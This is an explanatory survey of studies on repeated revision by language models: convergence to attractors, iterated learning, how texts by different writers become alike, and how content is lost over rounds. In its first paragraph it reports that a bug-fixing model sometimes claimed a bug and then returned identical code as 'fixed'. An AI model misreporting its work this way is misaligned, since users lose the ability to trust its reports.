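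In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), repeated bug-fixing by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature zero also ended in fixed points or cycles. The cycles were longer and took longer to reach when the model replaced one section of code at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. Some fixed points had little to do with whether the code was correct. The model sometimes reported a bug and then supplied a "fixed" section identical to the old one, or tried to replace a section that did not exist.

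With random sampling, a chain may still leave a sink, though rarely. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked an image generator to a program that describes images, then used each description to generate the next picture. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the pictures soon converged on a few generic themes, such as atmospheric cityscapes, regardless of how varied the prompts or how random the settings were. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in longer runs of up to 1,000 loops, the pictures became consistent after about 100 loops but sometimes jumped to another generic theme several hundred loops later. Stopping at loop 300 would have missed these jumps and made the first theme look final.

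Something similar may explain why the paraphrase chains had not settled even after 500 rounds. Geng and colleagues estimate that the influence of the current sentence shrinks by 30 to 41 percent per round, which would make it negligible after about 20 rounds. But their estimates treat all the sentences outside a chain's core as a single state. This probably hides slow movement among the rare sentences, which can change which sentences a chain returns to most often.

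### Pull and noise in a single property

Texts that never become identical can still become alike in length, tone or vocabulary. To see how, take one measurable property, x, and suppose that each round changes it as follows:

x′ = m + 0.6(x − m) + noise

Here m is the value the operator pulls toward, and x′ is the value after the round. The operator keeps 60 percent of the text's distance from m and then adds a random amount that averages zero.

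Let x be the average number of words per sentence, and let m be 20. If one text starts at 15 and another at 25, the gap between them is 10 words. The gap shrinks to an average of 6 words after one round and 10 × 0.6⁵ = 0.78 words after five.

Every round adds new noise, so the noise does not fade in the same way. If each round's noise has a standard deviation of σ, the spread of x settles where the pull removes as much variance as the noise adds. That happens when variance = 0.36 × variance + σ², which gives x a standard deviation of σ ÷ 0.8, or 1.25σ.

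Suppose that σ is one word and that the noise follows a bell curve. A reader guesses which text a revision came from by checking whether its sentences average more or fewer than 20 words. This guess is right 99.9 percent of the time after one round and about 62 percent of the time after five, and after ten it is hardly better than tossing a coin. The evidence of where each text started disappears even though sentence length continues to change by about 1.1 words in a typical round.

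Changing the multiplier from 0.6 gives other kinds of chain. At 1 there is no pull, and the noise accumulates, so texts wander further. At −1 without noise, x jumps from one side of m to the other and back, a two-step cycle like those in paraphrasing. Above 1, each round exaggerates whatever was unusual about the text.

Real texts may also differ in m. A model might favour 20-word sentences in news stories and 35-word sentences in contracts. Texts within each group would then become more alike, while the two groups stayed apart.

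### Learners who end with what they expected

The equation assumes a pull toward m without explaining it. The best-known explanation comes from research on how languages evolve. Griffiths and Kalish studied how a language changes over many generations of *iterated learning*, in which each person learns the language from the previous learner's speech and then speaks to the next learner.

Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a *prior*, the probability that the learner gives to every hypothesis before hearing any evidence. Hearing a sentence turns the prior into a *posterior*:

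P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)

In this formula, h is a hypothesis about the language and d is the evidence. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior need not be inborn or even specific to language.

In a simple example, each learner in a chain must decide whether the past tense of "dive" is "dived" or "dove". Each starts with a prior of 80 percent on "dived" and hears one sentence from the previous speaker. Half of these sentences don't contain the verb. The rest use the speaker's own form nine times in ten. Each learner then picks a form at random according to the posterior, so one who hears "dove" and becomes 69 percent sure of it picks it 69 percent of the time.

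If the first speaker says "dove", the first learner has a 59 percent chance of picking "dived". The chance rises to 74 percent for the second learner and 78 percent for the third, and it approaches 80 percent, the learners' prior probability for "dived". Griffiths and Kalish proved that this convergence to the prior happens for any set of hypotheses and any amount of evidence, provided that the chain cannot get trapped in some hypotheses or cycle through them at fixed intervals. Giving each learner more evidence slows the convergence but doesn't change the end point.

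The core of the proof is short. Suppose that 80 percent of speakers already say "dived". The sentences that learners hear then have just the mix that their prior led them to expect. Some sentences raise a learner's confidence in "dived" and others lower it, but the average over the expected mix must equal the prior:

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

So 80 percent of the learners will also pick "dived". The distribution of choices still matches the prior, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. It is the only one if the process can't get stuck on any form and doesn't cycle through forms at a fixed interval.

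The result changes if learners always choose the most likely hypothesis instead of picking at random. In the same example, every learner who hears a sentence without the verb now picks "dived", and the chain ends with "dived" 92 percent of the time. That figure would be the same whether the prior were 51 percent or 89 percent. As Griffiths and Kalish point out, choosing the most likely option can turn a weak preference into a strong one.

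Experiments with people support the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), each person in a chain learned a numerical relationship from examples, then supplied the examples for the next person. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that the chains arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever the starting relationship. It also cites later work in which learners who did not follow Bayes' rule behaved similarly, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough to produce the effect.

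*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) works out how such a chain could keep teaching its learners something. Once the chain has reached its stationary distribution, it can do so only if the process changes from one generation to the next, and a revision operator with a fixed prompt stays the same.

The outcome can also change when each participant can check the text against something outside it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which eight people took turns playing an unfamiliar video game. Each had only two lives and wrote advice for the next player. Results rose along the chain almost as they did for single players with unlimited lives. Each player could test the advice in the game, whereas a model in a plain revision chain has only the latest text.

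### How well the theory fits a prompted model

A revision chain meets some of the assumptions by definition. The same operator acts in every round, and it receives only the previous version.

Griffiths and Kalish also assume that learners interpret evidence using accurate knowledge of how the previous speaker produced it. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because nothing ensures that a model interprets text using the same probabilities it uses to write. A rewriter also does not have to infer a hypothesis and write new text from it, because it can copy any part of the whole text in its input. Treating the intended meaning as the hypothesis and the wording as the evidence would be a loose translation of the theory.

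Copying passes a lot of evidence from one version to the next. In the theory, this only slows a chain's convergence, but the delay could be longer than any chain that anyone runs. If the model copies a passage every time, the passage is a sink and never changes. A model therefore won't necessarily turn every document into the document it is most likely to produce. The theory fits best where the instruction leaves a choice open and the text gives little reason to choose one option over another, such as "stunning" over "breathtaking".

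The theory also requires hypotheses to be chosen at random, in proportion to their probability. Running the program at temperature zero is closer to always choosing the most likely hypothesis, although the program picks the most likely next token rather than the most likely text as a whole. At higher temperatures the program samples, but its answers may still vary little.

### Using chains to measure a model's expectations

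If the theory holds for a model, running a chain can reveal the model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4 at temperature 1. They gave the model a man's age and asked it to predict his lifespan. For each following round, they drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds and treated the final answers as GPT-4's prior.

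They repeated this for film earnings, cake baking times and other quantities, and the most common values matched those from human chains. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate them. They compared the results by eye because the human data were available only as graphs.

Zhu and Griffiths ran a stricter test, using the prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. This prior helped only a little compared with one that treated all possibilities as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes on, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.86 with the measured prior and 0.85 with the uniform one. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the average error was slightly larger with the measured prior.

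In the coin-toss experiment, GPT-4 saw the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in 100, and its prediction set the odds for the next ten tosses. The chains drifted toward coins that always or never came up heads, even though it would be odd to expect most coins to be completely biased. Chains of human predictions drift in much the same way.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that needs no prior. Suppose a model scales up its input, so that three heads in ten tosses become 30 in 100. The next ten tosses, drawn at that rate, might by chance contain two heads or four, and the model scales up that number. Eventually a round has no heads or only heads, and every later round is the same. Since the random changes average zero, a chain that starts with three heads has a 30 percent chance of ending with all heads and a 70 percent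 chance of ending with none. Chance alone moves the chain to an extreme, and Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

Cui and Yu vary the starting value, because a true prior should produce the same end distribution whatever the start. On coins, GPT-4o-mini failed this test, and its results depended on the start much as simple scaling predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with answers centred on fair coins. GPT-4o nearly always ended with all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one extreme where a chain could get stuck. Every model passed on lifespans. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could come from either a prior or simple scaling.

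A chain of rewrites may end at a particular form because the model is biased towards it, or because the form is easy to enter by accident and hard to leave. For example, a model with no bias against pound signs may still drop one by accident, and later rewrites may never restore it.

### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured attractors directly, without assuming that models have priors. The researchers chose 20 human texts that differed widely in four properties and passed each through chains of 50 rounds. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and ran every combination five times.

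The model had three tasks. The most constrained, and the only one that is revision in the ordinary sense, was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. The second was to write a new text inspired by it, and the third was to continue it.

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

For a line with intercept I and slope s, the attractor's position is the value the line leaves unchanged, I ÷ (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose a text's final length is 600 characters plus 0.4 times its initial length. A text of 2,000 characters then ends at 1,400, and one of 500 ends at 800. The attractor is at 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A strength of 1 means the initial value has no effect on the final one, and a strength of 0 means there is no pull.

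| Property | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A classifier's probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1 | Fell quickly to near 0; the strongest attractor |
| Positivity | Sentiment score from −1 to 1 | Rephrasing largely preserved the initial range; the two open tasks made texts more positive |
| Difficulty | An index based on long sentences and hard words, roughly in years of schooling | Sometimes unchanged after one round but very different after many |
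| Length | Number of characters | Fell on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3; rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B |

Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, taking inspiration from it produced weaker ones, and rephrasing it produced the weakest. This fits the Bayesian account, because the model has to supply more of the text itself when the instruction ties the output less closely to the input. A higher temperature also strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing, where the input already constrained the output little. The temperature result comes from a single model, the smaller Llama 3. The ranking of the tasks is better supported, because it held with 100 initial texts and with differently worded prompts.

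A model's output after one round doesn't reliably predict its output after many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's writing was at first less toxic than that of the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic. A developer who wanted the less toxic model for a long chain would have chosen wrongly by comparing single outputs.

The figures for strength need careful interpretation because the line compares only the start with round 50. With a multiplier of 0.6 in the earlier equation, almost none of the initial difference would remain after 50 rounds, and the strength would be 1. A strength of 0.6 over 50 rounds could mean that a very weak pull removes about 2 percent of the difference each round, or that the texts moved quickly at first and then stopped at separate places. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors from the first ten rounds,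 compared them with the texts at round 50, and judged by eye that the method worked.

A straight-line fit can also identify only one attractor. With both Llama 3 models, the texts split into two groups by positivity, and a single estimated position may fall between them, where few texts end up. More generally, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that claims about regions of attraction are fragile for language models, because researchers see only text that sampling has already affected.

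### Two models in conversation

A related pull appears when models talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model in favour and the other against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. As in a revision chain, the output of one call becomes the input of the next, but each speaker writes a reply instead of a new version and can draw on earlier turns.

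Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated copies of themselves, the replies started in a similar region and then separated by model. The average squared distance from one model's final replies to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within its own replies. The pattern remained when neither speaker had a side to defend. The separation reflects style and framing more than subject, since subtracting the topic average removes most of the difference between debates about different policies.

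When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer than when each model debated itself. The replies of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 percent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart.

Models also differed in how far their partners moved them. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it ends where its partner would have, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku moved less than each of its five partners, though only slightly less than Qwen. The result for GPT-4.1 nano is weaker evidence of a general trait, because its only partner among the reported pairs was the closely related GPT-4o mini.

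These numbers measure movement along the line between two models' usual end points. The models also moved away from this line, by 73 to 89 percent of its length on average, so a conversation did more than blend two styles. Some of the influence was easy to recognise in the text, as when Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as it often did. Opinions followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept its strong position.

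Some conversations seem to amplify a trait with each turn rather than pull it toward an average. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that over 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received. Ko and Geiping consider the phenomenon still poorly understood.

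### Why would different models share an attractor?

Models converge most clearly on low toxicity, but the evidence does not show that they all have the same attractors. Length and debating style depend on the model, and Geng and colleagues found that different models settled on different sentences. Wang and colleagues, however, could switch among four models without breaking the paraphrase cycle, which suggests that the models shared at least some tendencies in wording.

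Shared training data is one plausible cause. Hintze proposes this for the image loops, whose convergence persisted across four image generators and four describers. He argues that the models learned from millions of pictures, and that what those pictures have in common is what people like to photograph. Text models also learn from overlapping collections, so they could converge on the phrasings common in those collections. But the image experiments did not vary the training data, so they cannot confirm that it causes the convergence.

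Later training could also contribute. Companies train most chat models further on human judgments of good answers, and people largely agree that good answers are not rude. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. It strengthened the pull toward low toxicity, but the attractor was in almost the same place beforehand, so this training cannot be the only source of the pull. It moved other attractors more, making texts shorter and harder to read. Two models are too few to show how much the training usually adds to the pull toward low toxicity.

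Some of the agreement may come from the task itself. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open questions. The original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to the same question will look alike. With a fairer comparison, much but not all of the similarity disappeared. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

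Rewriting has the same problem to a greater degree, since the models all receive the same text as well as the same instruction. There may be only a few natural ways to rephrase a short sentence, in which case models with nothing else in common would still produce the same ones. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models on different collections of text, then having each one repeatedly rewrite the same varied documents, both before and after chat training. Human paraphrases of those documents would show how much agreement the task alone produces.

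## Do texts by different writers become more alike?

Usually they do, at least in style. When a language model revises texts by many writers, the new versions tend to differ less from one another than the originals did. There is good evidence for this after one round of revision, but little after many rounds. Whether the writers' ideas also converge is less certain, partly because the usual measures don't reliably distinguish a shared topic from a shared idea.

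### Individual gain and collective loss

Suppose 200 people apply for the same grant and each has a model polish the application. Every application may become clearer, but the reviewer may find it harder to tell them apart. No applicant would notice, because each compares the new version only with their own draft. Tests that score each text separately also miss this similarity. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave GPT-5.5's ten polished abstracts full marks for scientific style, and sounding the same would not have been a reason to lower their scores.

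Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe the process with a simple formula:

final style = (1 − λ) × writer's preferred style + λ × model's style

λ runs from 0, where the writer ignores the model, to 1, where the writer adopts its style completely. Suppose Anna prefers to write 10 percent of her sentences in the first person, Ben prefers 30 percent, and the model writes 16 percent that way. If λ is 0.5 for both writers, Anna ends at 13 percent and Ben at 23, so the gap between them halves from 20 percentage points to 10.

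If the developer keeps retraining the model on what Anna and Ben write, the model's figure moves to 20 percent, and the two writers end at 15 and 25, still 10 points apart. Retraining moves the shared norm but does not bring the writers closer together, as long as everyone conforms to the same degree. Personalized models, which learn partly from their own user's writing, can preserve more of the difference.

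Thejaswi and colleagues then let the writers choose λ. Each writer weighs the benefit of sounding clear and fluent against the wish to sound like themselves. A distinctive text also has some value to other people, but writers have no reason to consider it, so they conform more than would be best for the group. This conclusion depends on benefits that the paper assumes but does not measure, and its simulations use invented data. Thejaswi and colleagues also acknowledge that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing easier to follow.

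### Two thousand texts, rewritten once

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured the narrowing directly. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. The main experiment on style used 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote every text once per prompt.

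They scored each text for "writing complexity", an average of five features including vocabulary variety, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting. The table shows the change in variance for two of the twelve prompts, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Prompt | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
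|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Use the best syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Use the best syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Use the best syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. Sourati and colleagues summarize the reduction as 21 to 50 percent, which fits the significant results for rephrasing. Results for the grammar prompt were less consistent, ranging from a 25 percent fall to a 23 percent rise.

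Variance squares each text's distance from the average, so a percentage drop in variance looks larger than the change a reader would see. A drop of 21 to 50 percent means a typical text is 11 to 29 percent closer to the average. Several of the five features also depend on a text's length, so part of the drop could come from the rewrites being more uniform in length.

The content mostly survived. Eighty-seven percent of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by eye and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. These checks are good evidence that the rewrites kept the topic and main events, but not that they kept finer points such as how firmly a text states its claims.

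Sourati and colleagues also looked for the same narrowing in about 778,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts published since 2018. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly variance in complexity declined in all three collections. This is consistent with the experiment but does not establish that ChatGPT caused the decline. Variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, though more slowly, and in local news the share of AI-written articles did not predict later changes in variance.

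### Clues to the author

Rewriting removes some of the information a text carries about its writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups, to predict six personal traits of writers from their original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for all six traits but stayed above chance. For age group, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.351 to 0.260. Random guessing would score 0.244, so the classifiers lost 85 percent of their advantage over guessing, compared with 36 percent for gender.

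The errors were also skewed. After a model had rewritten speeches by members of Congress, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and overestimated speakers' ages.

However, these classifiers were trained only on unrevised text. A rewrite may replace one clue with another, which a classifier trained on rewritten text might find. To check, Sourati and colleagues looked at particular kinds of words. The difference between men and women in the use of negative emotion words shrank by about two-thirds after rewriting, which is a real loss. But the researchers also count as lost some links that barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to stop being statistically significant. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words did not weaken at all.

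*Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether a rewritten personal narrative was still closer in style to its own source than to any of 299 others. The texts averaged only 244 words. Even with the model that preserved style best, the method matched fewer than 15 percent of the rewrites to their sources. A random guess would be right only once in 300 tries, so a success rate near 15 percent would still mean that some writers remained recognizable.

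### Essays that their authors also revised

Any revision changes a text, including one by the author. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares revisions by language models with the writers' own. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five prompts that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

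Researchers turned every draft into an embedding and plotted them all on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been.

The models also changed the wording of different essays in similar ways. The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 percent. When the models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent, which made the essays less personal. One student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". Gemini's expanded version replaced this with a more generic phrase, saying that the cars "once seemed like futuristic fiction".

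Revision in a common direction makes essays more alike only if those that start far from the shared region move further toward it. If every essay moved the same distance the same way, they would all stay as far apart as before. The essays appear to converge in the maps, but a flat map leaves out most of an embedding's dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew similar maps of metaphors by different models, the two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

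Abdulhai and colleagues emphasize that the shifts were large even for "minimal" edits, but their prompt for these edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not how much of it the model changes. With the expert's comments included, the average shift was 0.23 to 0.31, depending on the model, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 for the prompt to expand the essay.

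The grammar prompt is a better test of whether a model can limit its changes. Without the expert's comments, it moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013, measured with a different embedding model whose scale is not comparable with the first. Adding the comments raised this to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Since many comments concerned content, the models may have been responding to them rather than exceeding their instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues report, with examples, that the models frequently changed a student's conclusion even under the minimal and grammar prompts. Measured by embeddings, though, a narrow request with no other guidance avoided most of the shift.

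### When writers decide how much to delegate

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Of those with access, 28 generated little or none of their text with the model, and 27 relied on it heavily.

The proportion of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 30 percent of the essays written alone had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51 percent. The paper's introduction calls this a 70 percent change in stance "from for/against to neutral", which a reader could easily take to mean that 70 percent of the essays switched.

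The heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster on the map, while light users' essays were about as spread out as the control group's. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone. Anyone judging by satisfaction alone would therefore not have noticed that the essays were becoming more alike.

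This comparison is weaker than it looks because the participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and more of their essays would then have been neutral even without the model. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem but would dilute any effect of heavy use.

Writers can recover part of their style by editing what the model produces. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edits made model drafts more varied, but not as varied as texts people wrote unaided. An edited draft resembled other people's edited drafts more than its editor's own unaided writing, by 1.14 standard deviations, a large difference. It was still closer to its editor's usual style than to anyone else's usual style.

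The average effect across many experiments is smaller. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who did creative work with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

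The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common and also found a small loss of variety.

These figures do not carry over directly to revision, because a writer who asks a model to polish a text has already supplied the content instead of getting it from the model. The average effect of revision could be smaller for ideas and larger for style.

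De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that AI use can improve each person's work even as the work of different people becomes more similar. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes the same pattern among chatbots. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most tests, a single chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

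### Alike in meaning, different in form

Much of the case for convergence depends on embedding scores, which compare two texts with a single number. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that number with 25 separate measures. It draws on at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open questions. The models wrote these answers from scratch rather than revising a text, so the results concern what models tend to write without a source.

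For every measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) ÷ (D_random − D_intra)

where D_inter is the average distance between answers to the same question from different models, D_intra is the distance between answers from the same model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all questions and models. N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 if they are no closer than a random pair.

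With embeddings, the three distances are 0.176, 0.101 and 0.895, so N is 0.719 ÷ 0.794, or about 0.91. By this measure, the models are nearly interchangeable in what they write about. Their wording differed more, with N at only 0.34 when Qiu and colleagues counted shared sequences of words instead. For the stock phrases with which models open and close their answers, N was about 0.1.

Human readers noticed differences that the embeddings missed. For 90 pairs of answers, embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, while a sentence-by-sentence comparison reached 0.61. Embedding scores had almost no relation to ratings of similarity in form, which depended mostly on features such as lists and length. This is a reason for caution about the essay maps, which are also built from one embedding per text.

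The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five families of open models between 2024 and 2026. Different models' answers became 10 percent closer when measured by embeddings, but 9.6 percent further apart when compared sentence by sentence. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them.

However, each model also became more repetitive. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The growing differences between models may help preserve variety among writers who use different models, but they don't help when writers all use the same one.

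Even the similarity in meaning arises partly because the answers respond to the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8 in embedding similarity, the threshold for convergence in an influential earlier study. Pairs in the earlier study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. It is also visible without embeddings, since 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models included a river, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

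They also pointed out that the earlier study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers. In all 13 languages it covers, two answers from one model were, on average, more alike than answers from two different people. With one of its embedding models, this was true for 285 of 299 combinations of model and language. The average difference does not depend on embeddings, because it remained in every language when the paper compared answers only by their shared four-character strings.

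### What happens over many rounds

All these results come from a single rewrite, a single answer or one writing session. If a text is rewritten repeatedly, much of the narrowing may happen in the first round, because a model probably changes a text less once it is already in a model's style. In *ARB* (2026), the average similarity between a text and its rewrite was 0.886 when a person had written the text and 0.949 when the same model had. Extrapolating from one round could therefore overstate the loss. If each round removed 30 percent of the variance in style, only 17 percent would remain after five rounds, but more would remain if later rounds removed less.

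Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran loops that alternated between pictures and descriptions for 100 rounds. They began with 100 descriptions, which a search procedure had selected to be as different from one another as possible, and ran each at seven temperatures, making 700 chains.

One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military operation. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious room with red furnishings and nobody in it. Other chains ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. After about 20 rounds, the change from one description to the next had levelled off but did not fall to zero. The chains kept producing new pictures within a small range of subjects.

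Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, with much the same themes at every temperature. They call the results "nearly identical visuals", which overstates the finding, because the pictures converged on familiar subjects rather than on 12 images. Their method, k-means clustering, divides any collection into groups, and they chose 12 because adding more barely improved the fit. One group combines domestic scenes with food, and another combines landscapes with animals.

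This process also loses more than text revision has to. A model that revises text can copy what it should keep, but a caption of a few sentences cannot record everything in a picture, so the image generator must fill the gaps with something plausible. Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, notes in Fortune that the same would happen if people wrote the captions. Still, the wording of the descriptions seems to matter. When Hintze and colleagues tried other models, the choice of model that wrote the descriptions explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of image generator.

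In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three models exchange text for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words, but the range of meanings narrowed. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length were more varied. None of the 13 remedies tested, including mixing different models and training for diversity, reliably restored coherent variety. At the highest temperature, one model's vocabulary grew 36-fold while the variety of meanings fell even further.

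These conversations show that new wording can hide a lack of new content. They do not test whether different writers' texts converge, because the models had no source text to preserve and all runs of a given model started from the same instructions.

The closest evidence on repeated revision of text is the telephone game that Perez and colleagues ran for 50 rounds. Whether texts became more alike depended on the property measured. Repeated rephrasing removed nearly all differences in toxicity but left most of the original range in sentiment, from negative to positive.

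Nobody seems to have measured how the variation among texts in a large collection changes with each round of revision. This would be simple to do with the 2,000 texts that Sourati and colleagues used. If polishing works as it did on the conference abstracts, variation should fall mostly in the first two or three rounds. Each text would then stop changing at a version of its own, and any remaining differences between the writers would persist.

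## How much of a document's content survives many rounds?

The share of content that survives ranges from nearly all to almost none. In one experiment, small models lost few facts over a hundred translations into French and back, but lost them quickly when the other language was Thai. Stronger models from early 2026 lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 demanding edits, mostly in a few large failures. An agent that rewrote its own notes shrank them by more than 99 percent in a single step.

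### A hundred translations

The lorry driver's story, in which a fine turns into compensation, comes from an experiment by Mohamed and colleagues. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news from 2024). Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated every text into another language and back 100 times.

Translating through French, German or Dutch did little damage with either model, and translating through Thai did the most with both. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the first three languages resemble English and share its alphabet, and that models see more of some languages than others in training. The alphabet cannot be the main reason, because Vietnamese also uses Latin letters. With Mistral, text translated through Vietnamese lost facts slightly faster than text translated through Chinese in all three collections,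 while with Llama it lost them more slowly. The difficulty of a language therefore depends partly on the model, which suggests that the model's proficiency in the language matters more than the alphabet.

The published rates are useful only for ranking the languages. For Llama on news, the "average gradient" of the factual score, which runs from 0 to 1, is −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. This cannot be the average loss per round, because at Mistral's −0.038 for Thai, even a perfect score would fall to 0 within 27 rounds.

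Chains that mixed languages and models show more clearly how quickly content is lost. In the most complex one, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only 5.4 percent of the claims in the resulting text. After 100 rounds it supported 4 percent, so nearly all the loss occurred in the first ten rounds.

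The effect of adding a second model depended on the language. In translation through Thai, a chain that mixed Llama and Mistral lost facts more slowly than Mistral alone but faster than Llama alone. Through French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone.

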